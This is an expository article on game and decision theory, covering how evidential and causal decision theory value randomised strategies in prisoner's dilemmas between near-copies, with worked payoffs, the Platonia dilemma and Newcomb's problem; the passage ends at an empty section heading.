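# Randomised strategies and cooperation when agents treat their choices as evidence about others

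## The games and the two rules for valuing a choice

Game theory studies decisions in which one person's outcome depends on what others decide. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the name and the story, in which a prosecutor offers each of two suspects in separate cells his freedom if he confesses and his accomplice stays silent.

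Much of the literature on the game concerns players who meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other. A smaller body of work, mostly by philosophers and decision theorists, concerns players who resemble each other and meet only once. A player who believes that the other reasons as it does may take its own choice as evidence of the other's, and cooperate for that reason. If the players can also toss coins, each can cooperate with some probability instead of for certain. Each player must then work out how its coin toss, or its decision to use a coin, relates to the other player's. Decision theory has standard accounts of both the resemblance and the coin, but they developed separately and rest on different assumptions about what can be inferred from a player's choice.

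### The running example

Each player receives the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator the "sucker" payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In the running example, T is 10, R is 4, P is 1 and S is 0. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
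|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings 10 instead of 4 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Up to this point, any numbers in the right order would do. The 10 matters because when one player cooperates and the other defects, they get 10 between them, whereas mutual cooperation gives them 8. Many presentations of the game rule this out by requiring that R be at least half of T + S, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls RCA after Rapoport, Chammah and Axelrod, who used it. Here R is 4 and half of T + S is 5, so the condition fails.

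Because of this failure, both players can gain by randomising. If two players who were certain to cooperate each defect instead with a small probability e, independently of the other, mutual cooperation becomes less likely by about 2e, which lowers each player's expected payoff by about 8e. Each of the two split outcomes becomes more likely by about e, and since a player gets 10 in one and 0 in the other, this adds about 10e. Each player therefore gains about 2e overall. Larger probabilities of defection can also help. If both cooperate with probability 3/4, each can expect 4 × 9/16 + 10 × 3/16 + 1 × 1/16, or about 4.19, which is more than the 4 that certain cooperation brings.

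If the players toss coins in private, they will sometimes both defect. They would do better with a coin that both can see, because they could agree that one defects on heads and the other on tails, which gives each an expected payoff of 5. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, makes this point with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs (2, 0, 6 and 1) violate the RCA condition in the same way. He adds that the players would not keep to the agreement, because whoever is assigned to cooperate always gains by defecting.

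### Playing against a near-copy

If the other player is a replica, built so much like the first that the two necessarily make the same choice, they can only get 4 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. It can then seem obvious that the player should cooperate. It can also seem obvious that the player should defect, since its choice can't affect the replica and defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the replica does. These reactions reflect two different rules for valuing a choice.

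Evidential decision theory (EDT) values a choice by the outcome to be expected on learning that one has made it. Write a for the player's own action, b for the other's and u(a, b) for the payoff. The evidential expected utility of a is

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b), summed over the other's possible actions b,

where P(b | a) is the probability of b given a. Causal decision theory (CDT) values a choice by what it brings about, holding fixed whatever the choice cannot influence. It replaces P(b | a) with the probability that the other would do b if the player were to do a. When neither player can influence the other, this is simply P(b), and the causal expected utility is

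U(a) = Σ P(b) × u(a, b).

Against an exact copy the evidential sum is short. Cooperating makes it certain that the copy cooperates, so V(cooperate) = 4. Defecting makes it certain that the copy defects, so V(defect) = 1. For the causal sum, let q be the player's probability that the copy cooperates. Then U(cooperate) = 4q and U(defect) = 10q + (1 − q) = 1 + 9q. Defection is ahead by 1 + 5q, which is positive for every possible q, so the causal theorist can recommend defection without first settling what the copy will do. (The recommendation also survives the player's becoming certain that it will defect, a test that causal theorists call ratifiability.)

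Each side can object to the other's calculation. A causal player who is nearly sure that both will cooperate values defection at almost 10, while believing that it cannot get that payoff against an exact copy. An evidential player cooperates even though it knows that defecting would add between 1 and 6 to its payoff, whatever the copy does.

A near-copy matches the player's action with probability r, whichever action that is, and r = 1 for an exact copy. Then V(cooperate) = 4r and V(defect) = r + 10(1 − r) = 10 − 9r, so evidential theory favours cooperation when r is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. With the temptation of 5 and reward of 3 that appear in many treatments, the threshold is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The high temptation that makes randomising interesting therefore also raises the resemblance needed for evidential theory to favour cooperation. Causal theory favours defection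 whatever the value of r.

The disagreement is the same as the one over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick made popular among philosophers. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would also take a second box, which visibly contains a thousand dollars. Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), held that a prisoner's dilemma is two such problems, one for each prisoner, but Hurley and Bermúdez have both argued that the puzzles differ in important ways. A prisoner's dilemma built from Newcomb's boxes also always satisfies the RCA condition in dollars, which matters for randomising. Two cooperators get two million between them, while a lone defector gets a million and a thousand and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Anyone who comes to the subject through Newcomb's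 problem will therefore see only dilemmas in which the players get less money in total when just one of them cooperates than when both do.

Leslie (1991) goes further than Lewis on the evidential side. He imagines an exact double in the other half of the universe, who will throw a stone if he does, and says that he "quasi-causes" the double's throw. He concedes that this is not true causation, but holds that it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. Causal theorists deny that it is just as good, since they can grant that the double's throw is certain given one's own and still question whether one's own throw contributed anything to it.

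### Superrationality and the common cause

In *Metamagical Themas*, a collection that reprints his June 1983 column for *Scientific American*, the cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) argued for cooperation without using conditional probabilities. He reasoned that a valid argument compels every rational thinker alike, so players who face the same situation and rely on reason alone must reach the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then universal cooperation and universal defection. Each player prefers universal cooperation, so each cooperates. He calls such players superrational, meaning that they are rational, count on the others to be rational, count on them to count on everyone's rationality, and so on without end.

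Hofstadter took care to show that this involves no magic, though it sounds like magic to many people. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, and neither influences the other. Similarly, two distant counties may vote alike in election after election because their voters are alike and feel the same pressures. If you correct your own answer from 49 to 39, you change what you expect to find in other people's sealed envelopes, but not the answers inside them. Two choices have an evidential link when an agent's beliefs about another's choice depend on its own choice, without causal influence between them. On this account, the link comes from a common cause, a shared way of reasoning behind both choices.

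Hofstadter uses the long division and voting comparisons for the same purpose, but the first supports a stronger link between players' choices. Long division has one right answer, so two competent pupils match exactly, and a player who sees itself as a pupil doing a sum can infer what the other player will do. Two counties match only in their percentages, and next-door neighbours in either may vote for different candidates. A player who sees itself as one voter among many can therefore infer roughly how many people like it will cooperate, but not what any one of them will do.

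One can also accept that rational players will all give the same answer but deny that the answer is cooperation. Someone who finds the dominance argument valid will say that it applies to every player, so everyone will defect. Orthodox game theory relies on a similar premise. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that common knowledge of the game and of the players' rationality does not ensure that they play a game's only Nash equilibrium. It seems necessary to add that each player can replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its conclusion. The dispute is therefore less about whether players reason alike than about whether a player may compare universal cooperation with universal defection as though these were its options. Hofstadter himself calls it misleading to tell the player to take its pick.

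Most of his friends were unpersuaded. He wrote to twenty of them and proposed a single round in which each one's letter, C or D, would be played against each of the other nineteen, with payoffs of $3, $0, $5 and $1. Universal cooperation would have earned everyone $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Twenty acquaintances of one columnist are not a representative sample, but two of the replies are useful here. Chris Morgan could not see how to anticipate the others, so he flipped a coin and cooperated because of how it landed. Scott Buresh noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and concluded that about a third of the players would cooperate. He then worked out his best reply to six or seven cooperators and defected. He used his inclination as evidence about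 the others but did not use his final choice that way.

Hofstadter also considered letting players roll dice to choose their moves. If both players cooperate with the same probability p, his payoffs give each an expected 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which simplifies to 1 + 3p − p². This increases from p = 0 to p = 1, so he concluded that rolling a die added nothing to the standard game. His conclusion is correct for his payoffs, which satisfy the RCA condition, but not for the running example, where two players who each cooperate with probability 3/4 do better than two who always cooperate.

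### What a mixed strategy is

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as "cooperate with probability 3/4, defect with probability 1/4". Some games have no Nash equilibrium without mixed strategies. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, whatever definite choices the players make, at least one of them would do better by switching, but if both choose each option with probability 1/3, neither can do better by switching. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, but his proof leaves open what the probabilities describe.

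On the most literal reading, a mixed strategy is a deliberate lottery. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, gives the decision-maker a drawer full of coins of known bias. To adopt a mixed strategy is to pick a coin, toss it and act on the result. For Zollman, the defining feature of this practice is that the agent chooses to be less certain of its own action than it could be. He also requires that the coin's result be uncorrelated with the state of the world. A coin that came up "take the short flight" exactly when the flight was going to be on time would be effectively magical, and ordinary decision theory does not assume that agents have such coins.

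The probabilities can instead describe a population in which nobody randomises. For example, three quarters of a large group might always cooperate and the rest always defect, with pairs meeting at random. Each member then faces the same odds as against an opponent who randomises and cooperates with probability 3/4. The average payoff is also the same, about 4.19, but a cooperator can expect 3 and a defector 7.75. In evolutionary versions of the game, where higher payoffs mean faster reproduction, these proportions would not last long.

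Aumann prefers to interpret a player's mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do. He observes that serious people hardly base important decisions on a coin flip. Deliberate randomising is also conceptually puzzling, because a player in a mixed equilibrium has no reason to do it except to keep the others from deviating. John Harsanyi had shown in 1973 how mixed strategies could arise without it. If each player's payoffs vary slightly at random, and only that player knows how, then each has a definite best action, but the others can assign it only a probability. Aumann's interpretation drops even the variation in payoffs and assumes that each player knows what it will do while the others do not.

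Aumann's model includes a player's own action in the information from which that player forms beliefs about others. He anticipates the question of how a player's choice could help them guess the others' choices, and answers that it doesn't, because the player conditions on the substantive information that led to the choice, not on the choice itself. This will not satisfy an evidential decision theorist who thinks the act can provide evidence beyond what the player already knew before choosing.

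In ordinary game theory, a player's calculation is the same under all of these readings, because each gives the player the same odds. But once the players' choices are linked, different readings of "cooperate with probability p" can have different best values of p.

### Why standard theory never randomises here

Suppose a player sets a private device to cooperate with bias p, and believes that the other will cooperate with probability q. The expected payoff is the weighted average of the two pure actions:

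p × 4q + (1 − p) × (1 + 9q) = 1 + 9q − p(1 + 5q).

For a given q, this is a straight line in p, so its highest point between 0 and 1 is at one of the ends unless the line is flat. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, shows that this holds generally. Expected utility is linear in the mixture, so a mixture is never strictly better than the best action in it. As Zollman explains, there is no sense in diluting a better option with a worse one. Only a player who is indifferent between the actions it would mix may randomise, and it never has to, because either action alone would do just as well.

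In some games, an agent can be indifferent between its actions. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The textbook's payoffs are 0 each if both swerve, −10 each if both go straight, and otherwise 1 for the driver who goes straight and −1 for the one who swerves. A driver who believes that the other will swerve with probability 9/10 expects −0.1 from either action, so a coin of any bias is equally good. In the running example, indifference would require 1 + 5q = 0, but then the probability q that the other cooperates would be −1/5, which is impossible. The line therefore slopes downwards for every q, and the best bias is always 0. The same holds for every prisoner's dilemma, since mixing in a strictly dominated action always lowers the expected payoff.

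Zollman counts it in favour of the indifference condition that an agent who mixes only between equally good actions has no cause for regret when the coin lands. Hofstadter's superrational players lack that protection. In his Platonia dilemma, twenty people may each send a telegram to claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one telegram arrives. If all twenty must decide alike, nobody wins whether they all send or all hold back. Each therefore rolls a twenty-sided die and sends only on one particular face, which gives each a nearly 2 per cent chance of winning. Nineteen times in twenty, a player's roll requires holding back, and the player is then strongly tempted to send the telegram anyway. Hofstadter replies that someone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. For players with weaker wills, he suggests a button that rolls the die and irrevocably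 acts on the result. Similarly, if a player can irrevocably commit to a mixed strategy, Aumann treats that commitment as one more available action.

The straight-line payoff depends on q staying the same whatever p the player sets. Icard assumes that the agent's choice has no causal effect on the state of the world, but avoids assuming that the two are evidentially independent, since a common cause could make the agent's deliberation informative about that state. A causal decision theorist holds q fixed because the choice does not influence it, so defection gives the higher payoff. An evidential player who faces a near-copy must instead use q(p), the probability that the other cooperates given this setting of p, which may rise with p. Even if the two randomising devices are independent, the payoff then becomes 1 + 9q(p) − p(1 + 5q(p)), which need not be a straight line and can peak at a value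 of p strictly between 0 and 1.

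## Deciding what "cooperate with probability p" means

A player looking for its best p has to know how likely the other player is to cooperate at each p it might choose. Suppose the player and its exact copy each take a coin from a drawer of biased coins and toss it where the other can't see. If the player picks a coin that comes up "cooperate" four times in five, it can be sure that its copy picks a coin with the same bias. The tosses are independent, so the two coins may land differently, and only the player's choice of bias is evidence about its copy.

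Now suppose that the two players have no coins and each consults a published number instead. Game theorists usually assume, often without saying so, that the players' random sources are independent, but both players may be using the same source. *Quantum Game Theory* (2011) gives the example of the wheat price reported in the *Wall Street Journal*. Copies who read the same price and apply the same rule to its last digit will always do the same thing, so here the link is between their actions.

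The other player may also be a stranger who reasons so differently that the player's choice is no evidence about the stranger's bias or action. In all these cases the player can truthfully say that it cooperates with probability 4/5, but in the running example the best p is 0.8 with private coins, 1 with the shared number and 0 against the stranger.

### One probability, three payoffs

If two copies with private coins both set the bias p, they both cooperate with probability p² and both defect with probability (1 − p)². Each of the two split outcomes has probability p(1 − p). Each copy can therefore expect

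4p² + 10p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 8p − 5p².

This rises until p = 0.8 and then falls. At the peak it is 4.2, compared with 4 for certain cooperation, so randomising adds 5 per cent.

If two copies base their choices on the same random number, they both cooperate with probability p and otherwise both defect, so each has an expected payoff of 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. This is highest at p = 1, where it is 4. The number only determines whether they both cooperate or both defect, and since both prefer mutual cooperation, neither has a reason to give mutual defection any chance.

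Mixing doesn't help when the players' actions match imperfectly, either. In *A Case for Cooperation*, the player's expected payoff is the average of the game's value given that it cooperates and its value given that it defects, weighted by the probability of each action. This average is linear in the probability of cooperating, p, so no mixture beats both pure actions. Against a near-copy whose action matches the player's nine times in ten, cooperating is worth 3.6 and defecting 1.9. The expected payoff is therefore 1.9 + 1.7p, which is again highest at p = 1.

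The stranger's probability of cooperating stays fixed whatever bias p the player sets. If that probability is 0.8, the player expects 8.2 − 5p. A player who sets p at 0.8 then expects 4.2, the same as each of two copies with private coins at that bias. The cases differ when the player considers changing p. A player who switches to certain defection expects 8.2 against the stranger but 1 against its copy.

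In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn works with joint distributions, which give a probability to every combination of the players' actions. He notes that such a distribution may contain any dependence between the players, so one usually can't recover it by multiplying their separate probabilities. The table shows three joint distributions in which each player cooperates with probability 0.8.

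| How the two results are related | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 3.4 |
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 4.2 |
| Never both "defect" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 4.4 |

The players could get the last row by watching a public five-sided die and agreeing that one defects on a 1 and the other on a 2. This is a milder version of Aumann's visible coin, which gives each of them 5. Exact copies who can't communicate have no way to settle which of them takes the 1, so they would both apply the same rule to the die and end up in the top row. Private coins let them act differently without assigning roles.

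### When randomising pays

For any prisoner's dilemma, let X be the sum of the split payoffs, S + T. With linked biases and independent devices, each player expects

W(p) = Rp² + Xp(1 − p) + P(1 − p)².

The slope of W at any p is X − 2P − 2(X − R − P)p. At p = 1 this is 2R − X, which is negative exactly when X is greater than 2R. At p = 0 the slope is X − 2P, which is then positive because R is greater than P. The payoff therefore rises from p = 0, falls towards p = 1 and peaks in between, at

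p* = (X − 2P) / 2(X − R − P).

If X is at most 2R, the best bias is 1, because W either rises all the way from P to R or bends upwards. If it bends upwards, its highest point is at one of the ends, and R is the higher end. Two players with linked biases should therefore randomise only if the split payoffs sum to more than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation, that is, only if the RCA condition fails.

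In the running example, X is 10 and the formula gives 8/10. If the temptation were 8, the best bias would be 1, and if it were 20, the best bias would be 0.6. However large the temptation, the best bias stays above 1/2. With independent devices, a bias of 1/2 maximises the chance that one player cooperates and the other defects, but a slightly higher bias is always better because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.

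Spohn's own prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for a lone cooperator, 3 for a lone defector and 1 for mutual defection. The split payoffs sum to 3, which is less than twice 2, and independent devices give

2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p.

With Spohn's payoffs, linked biases give an expected payoff of 1 + p. Linked actions give 2p + (1 − p), which is the same, so cooperating with certainty is best under either assumption. In general, the payoff with linked biases exceeds the payoff with linked actions by p(1 − p)(X − R − P), which is zero here because X equals R + P. Someone who worked only with these payoffs could treat the two assumptions as the same without getting a wrong answer.

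For Hofstadter's payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, linked biases give the 1 + 3p − p² that he calculated and linked actions give 1 + 2p, but both are highest at p = 1. His letter to his friends also mentioned a second set of payoffs with a stronger incentive to defect, and he left his readers to work out whether dice would help there. They could have answered this by checking whether a defector and a cooperator together got more in total than two cooperators did.

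Even where randomising pays, the gain depends on the devices being close to independent. Suppose that in the running example both copies set p, and that with probability c their devices give the same result, while otherwise the results are independent. Each can then expect

(1 − c)(1 + 8p − 5p²) + c(1 + 3p).

With c at 0.2, the best bias is 0.875 and the expected payoff is about 4.06. Once c reaches 0.4, certain cooperation is best. The same calculation applies to a player who is sure that its copy shares its bias but unsure whether their devices are independent, with c as its probability that they aren't. This player loses more by wrongly assuming independence than by wrongly assuming that the actions will match. If it sets p at 0.8 and the actions turn out to be linked, it expects 3.4 instead of 4. If it cooperates for certain and the devices turn out to be independent, it expects 4 instead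 of 4.2.

Roemer (2010) offers a way to arrive at 0.8 without treating choices as evidence. *Kantian Equilibrium* considers games in which players choose how much to contribute, and defines a Kantian equilibrium as a set of contributions such that no player would like everyone's contribution to change by the same factor. If each player's contribution in the running example is its bias, and both players have the same positive bias, the only Kantian equilibrium is 0.8. Roemer's players consider changing both biases together because they ask what they would like everyone to do, while a player who treats its bias as evidence makes the same comparison because it expects the other's bias to equal its own.

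### The Platonia dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best p is 0.8 if the players' biases are linked and 1 if their actions are linked, and the payoff differs by a few per cent. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, where one of twenty people wins a billion dollars only if nobody else claims it, the choice between linked biases and linked actions determines whether the players have any chance of winning.

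If each of the twenty players claims with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of exactly one claim is 20p(1 − p)¹⁹. This peaks at about 0.377 when p = 1/20. At that value, the probability that nobody claims is 0.358, and the probability that two or more players claim is 0.264. With N players the best value of p is 1/N, and as N grows the probability of exactly one claim falls towards 1/e, or about 0.368.

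If only the players' biases are linked, the best p is 1/20. If their actions are also linked, so that all twenty claim or all twenty hold back, p makes no difference because the probability of success is always zero. If there is no link, a player who thinks that each of the others will claim with probability 1/20 has a 0.377 chance of winning by claiming and no chance by holding back, so its best p is 1.

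In *Acausal Trade*, Fox recommends a one-in-twenty chance of claiming, provided that "all players symmetrically make the same decision". This makes sense only if the players share the decision to use a twenty-sided die, not the decision whether to claim.

Readers of *Scientific American* disagreed about the same point when Hofstadter ran a lottery with a prize of a million dollars divided by the number of entries. Anyone could enter by postcard and ask for as many entries as they liked. Hofstadter worked out that 10,000 superrational players should each roll a die with about 6,667 faces and enter once if a particular face came up. The die has fewer faces than there are players because a second entry halves the prize instead of cancelling it. The expected prize is then nearly $520,000, even though there is a 22 per cent chance that nobody enters. If all 10,000 had sent one entry each, the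 prize would have been $100.

More than 2,000 postcards arrived, with some senders asking for a googol of entries or more, and the prize shrank to practically nothing. On 1,133 of the cards, the sender asked for a single entry. Many of these people congratulated themselves on having cooperated, because they thought of cooperation as a modest action. Hofstadter thought of it as setting the right bias and keeping to the result, so for him the real cooperators were the readers who had worked out the right die, rolled it and, in all likelihood, stayed out. He didn't give full credit even to those who had stayed out without rolling, whom he called well-meaning but a bit lazy.

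### What theorists take the probability to be

*Mixed Extensions of decision-form games* (2011) lists another interpretation of mixed strategies besides the deliberate lottery and the other player's beliefs. On this interpretation, a player randomises to hide its intentions, since an opponent can't discover what the player doesn't yet know. This explains why people randomise in Rock–Paper–Scissors, but copies in a prisoner's dilemma have nothing to hide from each other and need to randomise because they can't act differently otherwise.

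Spohn says a mixed strategy can mean either a mixture the player intends or others' beliefs about what the player will do. For dependency equilibrium, his own solution concept, he accepts only the second interpretation.

Treutlein (2023) takes the same view in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He considers agents who are too far apart in the universe to influence one another but may still cooperate because they make decisions in similar ways. He treats a joint distribution over their actions as credences, meaning how confident one should be in each combination of actions. If the agents really randomised, he argues, their actions would naturally be independent, unless they had a device that was somehow correlated across the universe. He also proves that when the actions are independent, an action's conditional expected utility equals its ordinary expected utility. With independent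 actions, an agent in a prisoner's dilemma therefore has no evidential reason to cooperate.

Treutlein's argument holds if the agents' biases are already known. If two players are both known to have set a bias of 0.8, how one player's coin lands is no evidence about the other's. But the actions are independent only given the biases, so a player who has yet to choose a bias can still take that choice as evidence of the bias its copy will choose. In Treutlein's bargaining model, the players' options can include independent randomisations, and he extends Spohn's concept to continuous sets of actions partly for that reason. An analyst can therefore treat "set the bias to p" as an action and have credences about which bias the other player will set.

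Critics of superrational arguments have made a related objection. Even if symmetry shows that two players have the same strategy, it doesn't show that they will act the same way, because two random variables with the same distribution can take different values. This is correct, and it undermines any argument that infers matching actions from symmetry while letting the players toss private coins. It doesn't affect a player who cooperates with certainty, because identical pure strategies produce identical behaviour, or the case for a bias of 0.8, which depends on the coins sometimes landing differently.

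A small game shows the difference between the two views. Someone copies a person, and the original and the copy each choose A or B. They win only if their choices differ. They always lose if they always make the same choice, but they win half the time if each can randomise independently. Whether a human being and a perfect copy can do so is a question of fact. If each had a coin to flip, they could win. If each tried to pick a letter at random in their head, they might well pick the same one, because a choice that feels random could come from mental processes they share.

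A similar problem arises for the mirror principle, which Spohn attributes to Davis and Sorensen. According to this principle, which resembles Hofstadter's argument, two people in the same decision situation act in the same way. After the players toss their private coins, they may know different things and so no longer be in the same situation. The principle applies without dispute only before the toss, when the players are choosing their coins, and so it links the biases of the coins they choose.

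Psychologists have encountered the same ambiguity in explaining why people cooperate. *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012) defends the hypothesis that people cooperate to the extent that they believe others will respond to the situation as they do. Krueger and colleagues answer the objection that independent choices are uncorrelated by distinguishing two correlations. The correlation across players is zero after everyone has chosen, but the expected correlation within a single player, between its own choice and the other's, is positive.

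A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose a fixed share of a large population cooperates and players meet at random. Cooperators then meet other cooperators no more often than defectors do. But a player who doesn't know the share learns something about it from its own choice. If it initially considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely, its probability that the other player will cooperate is 2/3 if it cooperates and 1/3 if it defects. The unknown share correlates the players' choices as a common bias would, although nobody has set it. This positive correlation may still be too weak to justify cooperation. In the running example, cooperating would be worth 4 × 2/3, or about 2.67, and defecting would be worth 10 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or 4.

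### Telling the cases apart

An analyst can first check whether the split payoffs sum to more than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. If they don't, players should cooperate with certainty whether their biases or their actions are linked, so the analyst doesn't need to find out which. The analyst still needs to know whether either link exists, because without one the best p is 0.

If p only expresses an observer's uncertainty, or the share of a population that cooperates, no player can choose p = 0.8. A player can only choose to cooperate or defect, and the analyst needs the probability that the other player cooperates given each of those actions. The formula 1 + 8p − 5p² may still describe the average payoff in such a population, but players can't use its peak at p = 0.8 to decide what to do.

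If the players do use devices, the correct formula depends on where the random results come from. Coins tossed in separate rooms are independent. But two copies of a computer program that start their random-number generators from the same seed will get the same results, as will two people who apply the same rule to the same newspaper. In both of these cases, the correct formula is 1 + 3p.

The players' biases are linked only if the reasoning that leads one player to its bias is reasoning the other would also follow. Using independent devices doesn't by itself show this. Two players who both work out that 1 + 8p − 5p² peaks at p = 0.8 have good grounds to expect the same bias of each other. Chris Morgan, who tossed a coin because he couldn't anticipate Hofstadter's other friends, had much weaker grounds for expecting them to toss coins too.

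Finally, it matters whether the player can overrule the device. If pressing a button rolls a die and acts on the result at once, the player's last choice is the bias. After tossing an ordinary coin, however, the player still has to choose an action and consider what that action is evidence of, given that it has seen how the coin landed.

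## Valuing a randomised choice by what it is evidence for

When a button tosses the coin and acts on the result, the player's only action is setting the bias. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values that action by what the player can expect on learning that it has set that bias. This value can differ from the average of what certain cooperation and certain defection are worth, weighted by their probabilities. Against an exact copy, certain cooperation is worth 4 and certain defection is worth 1. If the copies' biases are linked but their coins are independent, a bias of 0.8 towards cooperation is worth 4.2, which is more than either. The weighted average is only 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1, or 3.4.

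EDT does allow an average here, but of different quantities:

V(set p) = p × V(set p and cooperate) + (1 − p) × V(set p and defect).

A player that has set its probability of cooperating to 0.8 expects its copy to cooperate with probability 0.8, however its own coin lands. Its expected payoff is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 if the coin comes up "cooperate" and 10 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 8.2 if it comes up "defect". Weighting these payoffs by 0.8 and 0.2 gives the correct value of 4.2.

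The shortcut fails because it uses 4 in place of 3.2 and 1 in place of 8.2. A player who decides to cooperate with certainty learns that its copy will cooperate too, while a player who cooperates because of a coin toss learns only that its copy is tossing a coin with the same bias. An evidential player therefore can't calculate the value of a bias from the values of the two pure actions. It has to consider what it would learn about the other player from choosing each bias.

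### Newcomb's predictor and the coin

Coins raise the same problem for Newcomb's puzzle. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks you to suppose that you have enormous confidence in the predictor. You could try to defeat him by leaving the choice to a coin. According to the online article *Newcomb's Problem*, Newcomb originally specified that the predictor would leave the closed box empty if you tried to decide by flipping a coin. In another wording, the predictor leaves it empty if he predicts that you will base your choice on a random event. This fits the order of events better, since he has to fill the box or leave it empty before you choose.

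Suppose the predictor never makes a mistake. Taking only the closed box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the short cut of averaging these values would value a fair coin at $500,500. But if you toss the coin, you can be sure that the predictor foresaw the toss and left the closed box empty. You get nothing if the coin lands on taking one box and $1,000 if it lands on taking both, so the coin is worth $500. Any coin is worth less here than taking only the closed box, and a fair coin is worth less than either pure action, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best coin is worth more than either.

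The coin's value depends on the predictor's rule for filling the box. If he filled it whenever you were more likely than not to take it alone, you could give the coin a just over one-half chance of taking it alone and expect nearly $1,000,500. If he filled it with probability p, where p is your chance of taking it alone, you could expect $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p). The short cut gives the right answer only under this last rule, where the best p is 1.

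Many statements of the puzzle don't mention coin tosses. The online article also says that Newcomb's rule violates algorithm-independence, roughly the idea that your payoff should depend on which boxes you take and not on how you decide. Under the rule, two people who take the same box may have different odds of finding money in it because one of them tossed a coin.

### When the link is only partial

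Exact copies are a limiting case. Suppose instead that the other player sets the same bias as the player with probability r, whatever that bias is, and otherwise cooperates at a fixed rate q. The coins are still independent. The player then expects 1 + 8p − 5p² if the other is linked to it and 1 + 9q − p(1 + 5q) if not, so

V(set p) = r(1 + 8p − 5p²) + (1 − r)(1 + 9q − p(1 + 5q)).

The slope of this curve is r(8 − 10p) − (1 − r)(1 + 5q). The first term is the effect of raising both biases together, and the second is what the player loses by cooperating more often with someone who won't respond. They balance at

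p = 0.8 − (1 − r)(1 + 5q) / 10r.

When this value is negative, the best bias is 0. The best bias is never above 0.8, which is its value for exact copies. If unlinked players never cooperate, it is 0.7 when r is 1/2 and falls to 0 when r is 1/9. For other values of q, it reaches 0 at r = (1 + 5q)/(9 + 5q), which is 3/7 if unlinked players always cooperate.

| Probability that the biases match (r) | Best bias if q = 0 | Best bias if q = 0.5 | Best bias if q = 1 |
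|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who expects more cooperation from unlinked players should therefore cooperate less. Against an unlinked player, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating if that player defects and 6 more if it cooperates, so a player gives up more by cooperating when unlinked players are more likely to cooperate.

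Jim Buhler works out the matching threshold for players who can't randomise in an *Appendix* to his account of when superrational players should cooperate. He lets a player assign some probability to being linked to the other and some probability to the other's cooperating if they aren't linked. With the running example's payoffs, his formula favours certain cooperation over certain defection when

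r > (1 + 5q) / (4 + 5q),

which is 1/4 if q is 0 and 2/3 if q is 1. (Buhler assumes the RCA condition, which the running example violates, but his threshold doesn't depend on it.) He treats a link as something two players either have or lack, and notes that being unsure of a full link is mathematically equivalent to believing in a partial one. The r in the formula for the best bias can be read in either way too.

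Between the two thresholds, a coin changes what an evidential player should do. If q is 0 and r is 0.2, a player who can't randomise should defect, but one who can should set a bias of 0.4. At r = 1/4, certain cooperation and certain defection are each worth 1, so a player without a coin is indifferent. A bias of 1/2 is worth about 1.31, a gain of 31 per cent, compared with only 5 per cent from mixing when the players are exact copies. In standard theory, a player who is indifferent between two actions gains nothing by mixing them.

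For some payoffs q makes no difference. Buhler shows that with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 the threshold is 1/3 whatever unlinked players do, while with the more familiar 3, 0, 5 and 1 it lies between 1/3 and 1/2. The likely explanation, which he credits to Treutlein, is that the first set of payoffs is additive: each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on its own action and a part that depends on the other's. This requires R + P to equal S + T. The value of a bias is then linear in p, so a player with additive payoffs also gains nothing from a coin. In the running example R + P is 5 and S + T is 10, so the player needs an estimate of q, and Buhler leaves open how it should form one.

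The formula also assumes that r is the same for every bias, but the other player is more likely to match a bias that can be calculated than one that feels about right.

### After the coin has landed

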